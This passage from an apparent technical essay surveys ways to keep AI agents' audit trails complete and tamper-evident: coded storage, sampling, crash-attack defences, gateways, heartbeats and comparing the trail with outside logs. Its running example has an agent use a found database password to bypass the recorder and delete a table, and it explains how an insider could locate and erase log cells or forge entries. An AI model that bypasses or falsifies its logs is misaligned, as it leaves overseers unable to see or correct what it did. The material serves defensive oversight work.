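| 4 | 9, 4, 10, 5 | Nothing is wrong |

An auditor who tried to repair the data after the third month would replace the last genuine fragment with a false one. Comparing the fragments during the first two months would have exposed the attack, but a large file has millions of such positions and the auditor checks only a few. Bowers and colleagues call this creeping corruption. Full copies have the same weakness, since the attacker can change the same block on one server after another until all the copies match.

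HAIL avoids the problem by turning some fragments into authentication codes. In the small example, custodians 3 and 4 would hold the line's values at two secret positions instead of at 3 and 4. An attacker who changed the data couldn't calculate the matching values without knowing those positions. But if custodian 3 stored the plain value, an attacker who knew the data were 3 and 5 could solve the equation for the position. HAIL therefore adds a pseudorandom number, generated with another secret key, to each of these values. Each resulting fragment helps both to restore the data and to prove that they are original, so the servers don't need to store a separate tag for each block.

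To test the servers, the verifier picks random positions and asks each server for a single value that combines its blocks at those positions. It can check the combined values much as it would check individual blocks, so each reply is only tens or hundreds of bytes. If a server gives too many wrong answers, the verifier downloads the fragments, restores the file and replaces the damaged parts.

Bowers and colleagues analyze a configuration of 17 servers, in which eight hold the data and nine hold the extra fragments. They assume an attacker can control three servers in any week. If the verifier checks often enough to detect 99.999% of serious damage to a server, they calculate about a one-in-a-million chance of losing the file over two years. This result is theoretical. They built and timed only the encoding, which processed 2 to 4 megabytes per second, excluding disk reads and writes.

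The calculation also depends on the servers being hard to compromise together. If one administrator's password gives access to all 17, the attacker doesn't need to compromise them one at a time. As with message authentication codes, anyone who can check the fragments can also forge them. HAIL would help an auditor that stored its own copy of a trail with several cloud providers, but it wouldn't help if the operator were the verifier and wanted to rewrite the trail.

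### Sampling when the publisher may be dishonest

Blockchain designers can't assume that whoever encodes the data is honest. A blockchain is a shared ledger whose blocks form a hash chain, and each block's header contains a Merkle root of the block's data. Small devices often download only the headers. A dishonest block producer can publish a header but withhold part of the data, which prevents anyone else from checking whether the transactions are valid. Withholding just a few bytes is enough to hide an invalid transaction.

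In *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018) propose that a device test whether data are available by requesting random pieces, a method now called data availability sampling. In its simplest form, the producer codes k pieces into 2k, any k of which are enough to recover the data, and publishes a Merkle root over all of them. To make the data unrecoverable, the producer has to withhold more than half of the coded pieces. A device that requests random pieces then has at most a 50% chance of finding none missing after one request, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. The layout is public, but this doesn't help the producer, because the data can still be recovered if only a small group of pieces is withheld.

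The producer can still cheat by encoding the data wrongly, because a Merkle root can cover any list of values, whether or not they lie on the right curve. Suppose it publishes a root over the fragments 8, 2, 9 and 4. Every fragment is available and has a valid inclusion proof, so sampling finds nothing wrong. But custodians 1 and 2 would restore the data as 3 and 5, while custodians 1 and 3 would restore it as 2 and 6.

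Anyone who has enough fragments can discover that the encoding is wrong, but they also have to convince the others. With the simple code, they would need to send all the original data so that others could encode it again. Al-Bassam and colleagues reduce the amount sent by arranging the data in a square and coding every row and column. A square of 32 by 32 pieces becomes one of 64 by 64. The proof then needs only enough pieces to rebuild one faulty row or column, along with their inclusion proofs. For a block of about 1 megabyte, the proof is roughly 27 kilobytes.

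In return, the producer can make data unrecoverable by withholding a smaller share, though still just over a quarter of the square. A device that samples 15 pieces will detect this about 99% of the time. The method also requires at least one honest participant to find the faulty row or column and get the proof to the others in time.

A producer might also answer the first few devices and stop just before it has released enough pieces to restore the block. Those devices would wrongly conclude that the data were available. Al-Bassam and colleagues suggest sending requests anonymously and in random order, so the producer can't choose whom to deceive. The devices also pass on the pieces they receive. With the 64-by-64 square and 20 samples each, about 280 devices together have a better than 99% chance of being able to restore the whole block.

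An agent's audit trail might have only one or two auditors. If an auditor takes 20 samples and the operator answers them all, the auditor has good evidence that the operator holds the data, but too few pieces to restore r5. The operator can still refuse to provide r5 when asked. Distributing the fragments to independent custodians before a dispute arises protects the record better than sampling an operator that holds all of them.

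### Sampling in Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs, adopted a version of data availability sampling called PeerDAS in its Fusaka upgrade, which Consensys' *Ethereum accelerated* (2025) scheduled for 3 December 2025. PeerDAS applies to blobs, large batches of data from systems that process transactions outside the main chain. These systems need the data to stay available to others for a limited time. Before the upgrade, every full participant (a node) had to download every blob.

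*EIP-7594* (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024) specifies a scheme that extends each blob of data with a one-dimensional code and divides the result into cells. The extended blobs form the rows of a table, and each node stores certain columns and samples others. Any half of the columns is enough to restore the whole table.

PeerDAS deals with wrongly encoded data by using a KZG commitment, a short value that fixes a polynomial. Each cell comes with a short proof that its contents lie on that polynomial. A producer who committed to the line 3 + 5x could prove that its third point was 7, but couldn't produce a valid proof for 9. Nodes therefore don't have to wait for someone else to report an encoding error. Al-Bassam and colleagues had anticipated that a one-dimensional code might be the better choice if producers could prove correct encoding efficiently.

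Tran, Truong and Le (2026), in *TCDA*, find that PeerDAS does not remain reliable in their model when an attacker sets up a very large number of fake nodes. An alternative design stores full copies of each part on many nodes, so one honest node per part is enough. But with 32 megabytes of coded data, some nodes would have to upload at 127 megabits per second, about five times Ethereum's recommended capacity. Tran and colleagues propose storing coded pieces instead. In their tests, this met Ethereum's deadline with 868 to 40,000 honest nodes, although reading a sample took 2.5 to 7.7 rounds of messages instead of about one.

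Fake nodes should be a smaller problem for an operator that chooses its custodians by contract. The slower reads shouldn't matter much either, since an investigator can wait a few seconds for a record.

### Available now or kept for years

Ethereum nodes have to keep their blob data for only about 18 days. Consensys' *PeerDAS* describes this as a moving window, so new data continually replace the old. The window is meant to give others enough time to download and check the data, and it does. But if an investigator asked for r5 six months after the run, the nodes could have deleted every fragment without breaking any rules.

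Keeping a trail for years requires regular checks and repairs as well as a good code. In an invented example, each of the four custodians has a 1% chance of losing its fragment in any month, independently of the others. Any two fragments restore the data, so r5 is lost only if at least three are gone. If nobody checks for five years, the chance of losing r5 is about 25%. If an auditor checks every month and replaces any missing fragment, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

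The monthly checks make this difference because three custodians would have to lose their fragments in the same month. If all four use the same cloud provider, or the same faulty software deletes their data, the losses are no longer independent and the real risk could be much higher. The auditor also needs to check every custodian, because twenty samples from a coded trail can show that enough of it survives to restore r5 today without revealing that one custodian has already lost its share.

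## Can a log be coded while it is still growing?

An agent's audit trail keeps growing until the run ends, but an ordinary erasure code needs all of its data at the start. The line 3 + 5x spread the numbers 3 and 5 over four custodians. If the recorder adds a third number, 2, the line becomes a curve:

f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² (modulo 11)

The four fragments change from 8, 2, 7 and 1 to 10, 10, 3 and 0, and restoring the data now takes three of them instead of two. Each additional number would change all the fragments again. Codes with separate check blocks have a similar problem, because a new record changes every check block in its group. The recorder could wait until it had enough records to fill a group, but until then the newest records, which an intruder most wants to delete, would have no protection.

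If independent custodians hold the fragments, the recorder can simply code each record separately as soon as it writes it. This doesn't work on a single host, because an intruder who finds all of a record's fragments on one disk can delete them together. The recorder could hide the fragments using a secret key, but it needs that key to place the next record, so an intruder who takes over the host gets the key too. The recorder can replace the key after every record and erase the old one, but then it can no longer find or check the earlier records. If it updates old check blocks and tags them with the current key, an intruder who has that key can also change and tag them.

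In *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs*, Blass and Noubir (2019) conclude that forward integrity and the need to add records one at a time rule out conventional codes. They designed a new code that meets both conditions, following their earlier work on intruders who use a crash to hide their activity.

### Hiding a deletion behind a crash

A computer that crashes loses whatever it hasn't yet written to disk. After a restart, the log may be missing its newest records, and others may be only partly updated. The current key can be lost too, because the operating system may delete the old key before it has stored the new one.

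An intruder can fake these signs of a crash. Suppose they take over the host after r8, delete r5 to r8 and the current key, and crash the machine. The auditor finds four valid records and no key, as might happen after a genuine crash. An aggregate tag doesn't show which happened, because a crash could have damaged it too. In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) credit Blass and Noubir with introducing this attack in 2017 and showing that it worked against every secure logging scheme that existed then.

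To judge whether a crash is a plausible excuse for missing records, the auditor has to know how many records a crash could destroy. Avizheh and colleagues estimated this for a Windows computer that could receive about 500 log entries per second and might hold them in memory for 30 seconds, so a crash could destroy about 15,000 entries. An agent that produced one decision record per second would have only 30 at risk, but the whole example run might fit into those 30 seconds. A recorder for an agent has time to force each record onto the disk before the agent takes its next step, which a system-call logger that handles thousands of entries per second can't easily do. If it does, a crash would be a poor explanation for the loss of four records.

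Blass and Noubir's first defence, called SLiC, encrypts each record and stores it at a random position in the file, moving whatever was there to the end. An intruder can't tell r5 from r1, and cutting off the end of the file removes records of all ages. A genuine crash affects only the records that the system was writing or moving at the time. The auditor, who has the initial key, can replay every placement and work out which records a crash could have damaged. If any others are missing, somebody has tampered with the log, though SLiC can't recover the missing records.

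### Mixing records together

The coded log can also be repaired. It uses XOR (written ⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing a string twice with the same second string gives back the original.

Suppose the recorder has three encrypted records, m1 = 0101, m2 = 0011 and m3 = 0110, and puts each of them into two of four cells:

| Cell | Contents | Value |
|---|---|---|
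| 1 | m1 | 0101 |
| 2 | m1 ⊕ m2 | 0110 |
| 3 | m2 ⊕ m3 | 0101 |
| 4 | m3 | 0110 |

If the first cell is lost, the auditor can start from the other end. Cell 4 gives m3 directly. XORing m3 with cell 3 gives 0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011, which is m2. XORing m2 with cell 2 gives 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101, which is m1. The auditor can recover from the loss of any other single cell just as easily.

The loss of two cells is not, and the damage depends on which two they are:

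| Cells lost | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | m1 and m2 restored, m3 lost |
| 2 and 3 | m1 and m3 restored, m2 lost |
| 1 and 4 | Nothing restored |

If cells 1 and 4 are gone, the auditor knows only m1 ⊕ m2 and m2 ⊕ m3, which gives two equations for three unknowns. Sixteen sets of records fit, including the false set 0110, 0000 and 0101. The auditor can see that two cells are missing but can't recover any of the records. In an ordinary file, losing two records would have left the third intact.

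Blass and Noubir (2021), in *Secure and encrypted logging systems and methods with data recovery*, a patent assigned to Airbus Defence and Space and Northeastern University, give the full procedure. The recorder starts with a table of cells filled with random-looking bits. For each new record it takes these steps:

1. It encrypts the record with the current key.
2. It uses the same key to choose k cells.
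3. It XORs the encrypted record into each of them.
4. It gives each of these cells a new authentication tag and an identifier for the key.
5. It replaces the key with the next one.

Adding a record changes only k cells, however many records the table already holds. An intruder who arrives after r5 is added has the next key but not the one used to choose r5's cells, so they don't know which cells those are.

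The auditor recomputes all the later keys from the initial one to find where every record should be. The auditor treats any cell with a wrong tag as missing, just as an outside Merkle root lets an auditor discard an altered fragment. The auditor then removes the initial random bits, solves the remaining equations and decrypts the results. If the equations contradict one another, the patent's procedure reports a failure instead of a list of records, since a crash couldn't have caused a contradiction. An intruder who holds the current key could cause this by writing conflicting values into the cells that key selects. The auditor would then know about the attack but wouldn't get the records from this procedure.

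### How much the code can repair

Blass and Noubir prove that the number of cells per record, k, can stay constant as the log grows, and five is enough in practice. They report that with k = 5, the table is 12% larger than the records combined. The table can restore every record if up to about √n of the log's n records are lost.

This result is good for crashes and small faults but modest against an intruder. For a million records, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the records, and that share shrinks as the log grows, from 1% at 10,000 records to 0.01% at 100 million. An intruder who wants to remove r5 can delete 2,000 cells, or all of them, about as easily as five.

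The code is guaranteed to repair a loss of up to 1,000 cells, and it may repair larger ones. If the 12% consists entirely of extra cells, a full table for a million records has 1.12 million cells. Restoring a million unknowns takes at least a million equations, so the auditor can't recover everything once more than 120,000 cells are gone. Even then, the deletion is obvious because thousands of tags are missing or wrong.

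The 12% itself needs some care. According to the patent, every cell has the same size, which is the length of the longest permitted record plus four times a security parameter. With the parameter at 128 bits, that adds 64 bytes for the encryption, the tag and the key identifier. The table below treats the 12% as extra cells and adds these costs:

| Records | Size of one cell | Size of the table compared with the records |
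|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 bytes | 1,064 bytes | 19% larger |
| All 100 bytes | 164 bytes | 84% larger |
| Average 1,000 bytes, longest 10,000 | 10,064 bytes | About 11 times as large |

The third row is the most realistic for decision records, because one tool call may have a few words of arguments and the next an entire email. The recorder could avoid most of the waste by splitting long records into equal-sized pieces, but the auditor would then have to recover every piece. Some of the 64 bytes would be needed anyway, since any log with forward integrity needs tags.

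The operator also has to choose the maximum number of records in advance. A table built for a million records takes up its full size even if the run produces only 100,000.

The other big drawback is that the log is hard to search. The records are encrypted, mixed together and scattered, so anyone looking for every record that mentions the bookings table needs the initial key and has to solve the equations first. With a million records, this takes far more work than reading a file. Engineers who debug an agent every day would probably also want an ordinary copy of the trail, with the coded table as a fallback. That would more than double the storage and give up the secrecy of the encrypted version.

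### An insider who watches the file change

SLiC hides the order of the records from an intruder who sees the file only once. Avizheh and colleagues consider an insider who can choose some of the events and look at the file after each one. An agent with ordinary user rights is such an insider if its account can read the file.

The insider's simplest attack is to copy the file after r4 and wait. Once the insider gains full control, they put the old copy back, delete the keys and crash the machine. The old copy was genuine when they made it, so every record is valid and in the right place. To the auditor, this looks like a normal crash after r4. Avizheh and colleagues prove that this attack defeats SLiC and argue that no scheme can stop it without some extra assumption.

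They don't analyze the coded table, but it seems to have the same weakness. A copy saved just after r4 was added is a consistent table of four records, and the patent's recovery procedure would not distinguish it from the latest version.

The insider could also compare copies made just before and just after r5 was added. The five cells that changed are the ones that contain r5, and deleting them removes it completely. In the small example, an auditor without cells 2 and 3 can restore m1 and m3 but has no trace of m2. The other records in the deleted cells usually have copies elsewhere in the table, so most or all of them stay readable. Five cells are far fewer than the 1,000 lost cells that the code can tolerate in a log of a million records. The repair guarantee is therefore useful only while the insider doesn't know which cells to delete, so it's important to keep the agent from reading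 the table during the run. Backups and disk snapshots need the same protection, since two taken close together also reveal which cells changed.

Avizheh and colleagues' own defence requires a small protected memory, where the recorder keeps two keys. An insider can't read this memory while the system is running normally, but may be able to after taking over. One key changes with every record, as in other schemes with forward integrity. The other changes at random, perhaps once in thousands of records, and the recorder uses it to tag the record at which it changes.

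If the insider puts back an old copy of the file, the slow key in memory will probably be too new to match it. They can't return the key to an earlier value, and deleting it looks suspicious, because a genuine crash would destroy the slow key only if it happened at the moment of a change. The tag on the record where the key changes also covers the previous slow key. Without this, the insider could test the current key on recent records to find the last change, and cut the log just after it.

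The difficulty is in choosing how often the slow key should change. If it changes often, genuine crashes will sometimes destroy it and cause false alarms. If it changes rarely, the insider can cut off many records without reaching the last change. Avizheh and colleagues calculate that the insider's chance of success is at most:

(1 − 1/a)^d × 1 / (⌊b/a⌋ + 1)

Here a is the average number of records between changes of the slow key, b is the number of records a crash could destroy, and d is the number of records the insider removes beyond b. ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

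In experiments by Avizheh and colleagues, a and b are both about 16,000. With these values, an insider who removes 1,000 more records than a crash could explain has up to a 47% chance of escaping detection. For 50,000 extra records, the chance falls to about 2%. These values are reasonable for a busy server that produces millions of entries, but most agent runs would end long before the slow key first changed. An agent operator would need much smaller values, which depend on writing records to disk quickly. The researchers suggest adding more slow keys that change at different rates, so that the keys can change more often with little risk of a crash destroying them all.

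The two-key log is faster than SLiC and much easier to search, because it keeps the records in order and unencrypted. Avizheh and colleagues timed both, along with an unprotected log, on 1,048,576 entries of 160 characters:

| | Desktop computer | Raspberry Pi 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected log | 2 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Two keys | 40 seconds | 324 seconds |
| SLiC | 96 seconds | 789 seconds |

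Even on the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the two-key log handled about 3,200 entries per second, which is ample for decision records. But the log only detects deletions, so an auditor still needs another copy of the records to recover them.

For an agent with a network connection, a simpler defence is to have a custodian hold a recent checkpoint, which exposes a shortened file whatever has happened to the keys. The recorder also has to force the records onto the disk before it sends the checkpoint, so that a crash can't explain any missing records. Avizheh and colleagues mention outside storage, such as a blockchain, but set it aside partly because a log would have to contact it so often. This is a much smaller problem for an agent, which writes one record per second or less.

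### Servers that update their own check blocks

HAIL, which spreads a file over several servers and embeds authentication codes in the extra check blocks, was designed for files that don't change. In *An Efficient Secure Distributed Cloud Storage for Append-only Data*, Sengupta, Nikam and colleagues (2018) explain that the servers can't update the check blocks without the data owner's secret keys, so the owner would have to download all of these blocks, recompute them and upload them again for every addition.

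Sengupta and colleagues avoid this by coding the data in two directions. Each addition is a new row, with one block for each server that holds data. The owner computes check blocks for that row and sends them to the remaining servers. Since each row has its own check blocks, later additions never change them. Each server also keeps a few check blocks for its own column, which it can update itself as the column grows.

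The update takes one multiplication and one addition per check block. One of the codes in the paper uses the multipliers 8, 2 and 3 for the first three blocks, modulo 11. If a server holds two blocks with the values 3 and 5, its check block is 8 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 34, which leaves a remainder of 1. When a third block with the value 4 arrives, the server adds 3 × 4 to the old check block and gets 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, without rereading the earlier blocks. If it later loses the 5, it can recover it from the other two blocks and the check block.

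The authentication tags are harder to update, because the servers can't be allowed to make their own. A tag has the form:

tag = mask + secret × block

The mask is a pseudorandom number that depends on the block's position. The owner can use the new data alone to calculate how much each check block will change, so it sends the servers only the corresponding changes in the tags.

If the mask stayed the same, however, a server could subtract a check block's old tag from its new one to cancel the mask. It could then divide the result by the change in the block to get the secret, and use the secret to forge tags. Sengupta and colleagues prevent this by including in the mask a counter that increases with every addition. The counter also exposes a server that ignores an update and keeps its old check blocks, because their tags no longer match the owner's current count.

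As a log grows, the number of check blocks per column stays fixed, so they make up a smaller share of the data and an irreparable deletion becomes harder to detect. In the configuration that Sengupta and colleagues tested, a column has 243 data blocks and 12 check blocks. If a server deletes 13 blocks, the column can't be repaired, and 20 random checks would miss the deletion about a third of the time. If the column grew to 2,430 data blocks with the same 12 check blocks, they would miss a 13-block deletion about 90% of the time. The owner can add more check blocks when their share falls too low, but the servers then have to read all their data again. The prototype limits the problem by closing each group when it is full and starting another.

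The prototype stored files of 1 to 5 gigabytes on 15 servers, nine for data and six for check blocks. It can restore a file after any six servers fail, the same protection that seven full copies would give, and it needs about 1.7 times the original storage, plus the check blocks within each column.

Sengupta and colleagues also allow for an attacker who controls every server at once. In HAIL, such an attacker could replace one row with a copy of another undetected, because both rows are valid and the servers' answers would still agree. In Sengupta and colleagues' scheme, each tag depends on the block's position, so the copied row fails the check. The owner can then detect the loss, but no code can restore data that every server has destroyed.

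Like HAIL, the scheme relies on an honest data owner. Its keys don't evolve, so an intruder who takes over the recorder can make valid tags for false versions of r1 to r8. In that case, honest custodians protect the old records by accepting additions but refusing to overwrite anything. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator would still need a checkpoint held outside the operator's control.

### On the host or outside it

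The coded table makes most sense on a machine that must work offline for long periods. The patent mentions aircraft control systems, and an agent that runs a robot or a vehicle could also have to work this way. If the machine crashes or part of its disk fails, the table may be the only way to recover the last hours of the trail. It may also restore records after a clumsy attempt at tampering. But every cell is on the same host, so an agent with full control can delete the whole table in one command, and an operator can erase it by wiping the wrong disk.

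An agent on an ordinary server has little need to code its log as it grows. A hash chain with evolving keys is simpler, and engineers can still read the records. For repair, it is better for the recorder to send its records to outside custodians as it writes them, because an intruder on the host can't reach them there.

Coding each new row separately, as Sengupta and colleagues do, suits those custodians well. The old fragments never change, so a custodian can refuse all requests to alter them. The check blocks within each column are less important, because they protect against small faults on a single server, which other custodians can usually repair. An operator with only three or four custodians might omit the check blocks and rebuild any damaged fragment from the other custodians' fragments. Decision records are small enough that even full copies may be practical, but the custodians could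 then read them unless the recorder encrypted them first.

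## What if the record is never written or never arrives?

Suppose the agent finds a database password in a configuration file, connects to the server directly and deletes the bookings table. The command doesn't pass through the recorder, so the audit trail has seven records with correct numbers, hashes and tags, but none for the deletion. Even if custodians store coded fragments of all seven and witnesses countersign every checkpoint, the auditor will find nothing wrong, because these measures protect only what the recorder wrote.

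There are four ways for the custodian to end up without a true record of the deletion:

| Failure | In the example run | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | The agent deletes the table over a connection the recorder doesn't watch | Seven valid records |
| Loss before storage | The recorder sees the command but drops the record before numbering it | Seven valid records |
| Blocked delivery | The recorder stores r5, but an intruder cuts the connection to the custodian | Nothing after r4, or a gap |
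| False record | The recorder stores and delivers an r5 that shows an engineer's approval | Eight valid records |

The second failure can happen without an attacker. Loggers can drop entries under heavy load, and even Nitro did so in the benchmarks by Zhao and colleagues. Designers of agent logs know about this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues, for example, explicitly state that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness.

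Zhao shows that omissions make it much easier to refute a claim about an agent than to support it. An auditor can refute "a person approved every deletion" with just one deletion and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover it. Supporting the claim requires evidence from outside the agent's log that would have exposed any unapproved deletion.

### Routing every action through a gateway

The most direct remedy for bypass is to make a gateway the agent's only way to affect anything. A gateway is a program that carries out the agent's requests to other systems and records them. In the example, only the gateway would have the database password.

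*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind for coding agents on macOS. The operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, and the agent can reach files, programs and the network only by sending signed requests to a separate program called a broker. Even reads of its own working files and calls to the language model go through the broker. Direct file reads would be faster, but the agent could then read a sensitive file without the broker detecting it.

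The prototype completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 workflows. An operator whose agent keeps getting stuck may be tempted to give it a second route, such as its own database password, which would let the agent bypass the recorder again.

A gateway can also record an action in too little detail. For example, the agent might ask it to run a script that changes a hundred files. A record of the request would identify the script and its arguments, but the auditor might need other evidence to find out which files changed. Commey's broker runs such programs in a separate sandbox without network access, but they can still write to the working directory.

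### Recording the action before it runs

Most programs do something and then log it. If the program crashes in between, the action has happened and there is no record of it. A gateway can avoid this by reversing the order:

1. The agent sends the gateway the exact command and its arguments.
2. The gateway checks the policy and looks for any approval the command needs.
3. It gives the request the next number, writes a record of the command and the decision, and forces the record onto the disk.
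4. If the write fails, it refuses the request.
5. If the write succeeds and the policy allows the command, it runs the command exactly as recorded.
6. It writes the result in a second record, with an identifier that links it to the first.

For an especially dangerous command, the gateway can also send the first record to a custodian and wait for a receipt before it acts. This protects r5 even if the command destroys the host.

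The order makes a difference if the gateway crashes at a bad moment:

| Moment of the crash | Gateway that logs afterwards | Gateway that logs first |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the command runs | No record, table intact | Request without a result, table intact |
| Just after the command runs | No record, table gone | Request without a result, table gone |

A request without a result doesn't show whether the deletion happened, but it gives the auditor a reason to look at the database. After a restart, the gateway shouldn't automatically repeat unfinished requests, because it could send the same payment twice.

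Commey's broker signs and numbers a record before it acts, and it stops if it can't write that record. If it fails to write the final record, it can't undo what the command has already done. The broker also returns receipts, so someone who keeps a later receipt can detect that an earlier record has disappeared.

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a similar sequence for irreversible actions such as sending an email or deleting a remote file. The system logs the request, then the decision, then success or an error. For reversible actions, it instead holds each change in memory until it can complete or cancel it.

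An agent that refuses to act without a record stops when its recorder fails. A full disk would stop a database cleanup, which is probably acceptable, but it could also stop an agent that controls a data centre's cooling. An intruder could fill the disk on purpose, and Commey leaves such attacks out of scope. A sensible compromise is to require a stored record for irreversible actions and let harmless ones continue briefly, with their records queued. The operator has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, because almost everything will seem urgent during an outage.

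### PunkGo and the limits of a sole writer

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a system for people who run agents on their own computers. In PunkGo, only one trusted program can write to the log. Zhang calls this program a kernel, although it runs as an ordinary process and isn't part of the operating system. When an agent submits an action, the kernel checks whether the agent may touch the target and has enough of its resource budget left. It then adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

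Zhang argues that the log is complete, meaning that the kernel records every action that passes both checks, but the proof is a sketch that has not been machine-checked. In a test with 20 actions, the kernel recorded the 15 permitted ones and rejected the other five without logging them. Zhang omitted rejections deliberately and suggests that a future version could log them as an option. That option seems essential for an audit trail, because an investigator would want to know if an agent had tried to delete the bookings table ten times before it found a way.

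PunkGo's bigger limitation is that it doesn't run commands. The agent runs a command, then submits an exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks that these have the right format, but not that they are true. An agent could therefore delete the table and report nothing, and the completeness claim would still hold because the kernel never received the action. Zhang acknowledges that the kernel records what agents claim to have done. The log is still evidence of who claimed what and when, but preventing agents from bypassing it would also require a sandbox or gateway.

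On a desktop computer, PunkGo's kernel took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process an action, depending on its type, and handled about 400 actions per second. This is more than enough for decision records. However, PunkGo has no defence against someone with root access (full administrative control of the computer), who can stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the Merkle tree. PunkGo can export signed checkpoints, and an outside custodian who held one could detect the rebuilding by comparing it with the tree, but Zhang leaves this comparison for later work.

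### Noticing that records have stopped

Numbering the records exposes a gap between them, but if nothing arrives after record r4, the custodian can't tell whether the agent is idle or an intruder has cut the connection.

The recorder can remove this ambiguity by sending a signed message at regular intervals, even when the agent is idle. Each message, often called a heartbeat, contains the time, the number of the latest record and the latest chain hash. If the custodian expects a heartbeat every minute and receives none for five minutes, it raises an alarm. If an intruder lets the heartbeats through but blocks r5, the next heartbeat gives 5 as the latest record number, so the custodian can tell that r5 is missing.

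Heartbeats with counts from each source could also have alerted Microsoft's customers to the missing logs in September 2024. But networks fail often, so the alarm needs a delay. An intruder can do a lot in five minutes of silence, but a shorter delay will cause more false alarms. Someone must also investigate the alarms, and a careless operator may start ignoring them.

*PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) protects security alerts on their way from a host to a central server, even if an intruder has taken over the host and controls the network. It keeps recent alerts in a fixed-size buffer and regularly sends the whole protected buffer, so it sends each alert several times before newer ones replace it.

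In an invented example, the buffer holds three decision records, and the recorder sends it after every new record:

| Transmission | Contents |
|---|---|
| A | r3, r4, r5 |
| B | r4, r5, r6 |
| C | r5, r6, r7 |
| D | r6, r7, r8 |

If an intruder blocks transmission A, r5 still arrives in B. To keep r5 from the custodian, the intruder has to block A, B and C. When D arrives, it starts with r6, so the custodian can see that r5 is missing. If the intruder blocks D as well, the custodian just goes longer without receiving anything. In a real system, the recorder would also send the buffer at fixed times, so that the custodian could tell an inactive agent from a blocked one.

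The buffer also needs protection while it is on the host. PillarBox uses evolving keys, so an intruder who takes over after an alert enters the buffer can't forge a replacement for that alert. The intruder can still destroy the buffer or flood it with new alerts to push the old one out, but the server would then detect invalid data or a gap. This would show that something had happened, but not necessarily what the lost alert contained.

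The design by Bowers and colleagues can also hide whether the host has raised an alert. Ordinary logging traffic can reveal this to anyone watching the network. An intruder who sees that a certain action triggers a message can avoid that action or cut the connection at the right moment. If every transmission is encrypted and has the same length, a buffer with a new alert looks the same as one without.

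In tests, PillarBox could protect alerts about a break-in meant to disable the alerting system, with little overhead. But the host must generate the alert and place it in the buffer before the intruder takes control, and PillarBox can't help with a command that never reached the recorder.

### Comparing the trail with other people's records

When an agent acts on an outside service, that service often keeps its own record. The gateway can attach an identifier to each request, and the service can store that identifier with its record of what it did. The auditor then checks the service's records and the audit trail against each other, looking for entries in either one that are missing from the other.

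Suppose the agent bypassed the recorder when it deleted the bookings table, and somebody later added a false record of a successful archive copy to make the run look better:

| Database server's log | Audit trail |
|---|---|
| Lists the tables | r2 |
| Fails to copy the bookings table | r4 |
| No entry | Successful copy of the bookings table |
| Deletes the bookings table | No record |
| Measures the free space | r6 |

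An entry that appears only in the server's log suggests that the trail is missing a record, while one that appears only in the trail may be false. Metere formalizes this check by requiring every observed change to correspond to exactly one approved and executed action in the log, and vice versa.

A mismatch still needs interpretation. In Zhao's case of the email missing from the agent's log, the agent might have sent it by another route, the log might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the same account. Giving each agent its own account would rule out the last explanation. Zhao also describes an auditor who finds no approval for an email because an hour of the approval server's log was lost when the operator moved its storage. The auditor can report the missing hour but can't conclude that nobody approved the email.

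The best evidence that comparison works on real agents comes from *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026). They studied the records written by harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. They kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded the harness's messages to and from the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Zhao's example of a hash chain that detected none of 28 falsified runs comes from this preprint. In 14 of these runs, the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written.

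In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their rules before the agents ran and then altered one item in each of 66 records. They detected 64 of the alterations by comparing the records with the second log. On 84 unaltered records, the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms.

The comparison also uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness refused them and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs, this or a similar problem left some of the model's tool calls out of the record. The missing calls were attempted but not completed, so a database server's log wouldn't have shown them. The second log showed them because it also covered the traffic with the model.

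Dai and colleagues then gave another model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the check would miss. New text never worked, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked in all 35 attempts. The researchers changed the check so that each genuine sentence could match only one entry, and this stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The stricter version also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

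The value of a second record depends on who controls it. An operator that runs the database server can delete the same entry from both logs. Records held by an email provider, a bank or a cloud company are more reliable, and so are the model provider's, at least for what the model wrote. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the second log exactly.

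The auditor should get these records directly from the service. If the service gives a signed receipt only to the agent, the agent can discard the receipt along with the decision record. Even a count of the requests the service handled during the run would help, because it would show that a record was missing. Zhao recommends naming an independent writer for every type of consequential action and limiting its records to the fields the auditor needs, since a second log can create its own privacy problems.

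### What attestation of the recorder would add

A dishonest operator can replace the recorder with a version that doesn't log unapproved deletions. Remote attestation makes this harder. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from someone with root access.

The check takes four steps:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the recorder's program when it starts.
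2. The recorder creates a signing key inside the protected area and never releases the private half.
3. The auditor sends a random number. The hardware signs this number together with the program's hash and the recorder's public key.
4. The auditor checks the hardware's signature and compares the hash with that of a version that somebody has reviewed.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer. If the check succeeds, the auditor knows which program holds the signing key. This could also stop an operator from keeping the first private key and signing a new history later, because the reviewed program would erase its old keys and never export them. Zhang suggests running PunkGo this way, with checkpoints held outside the computer, to defend it against root access.

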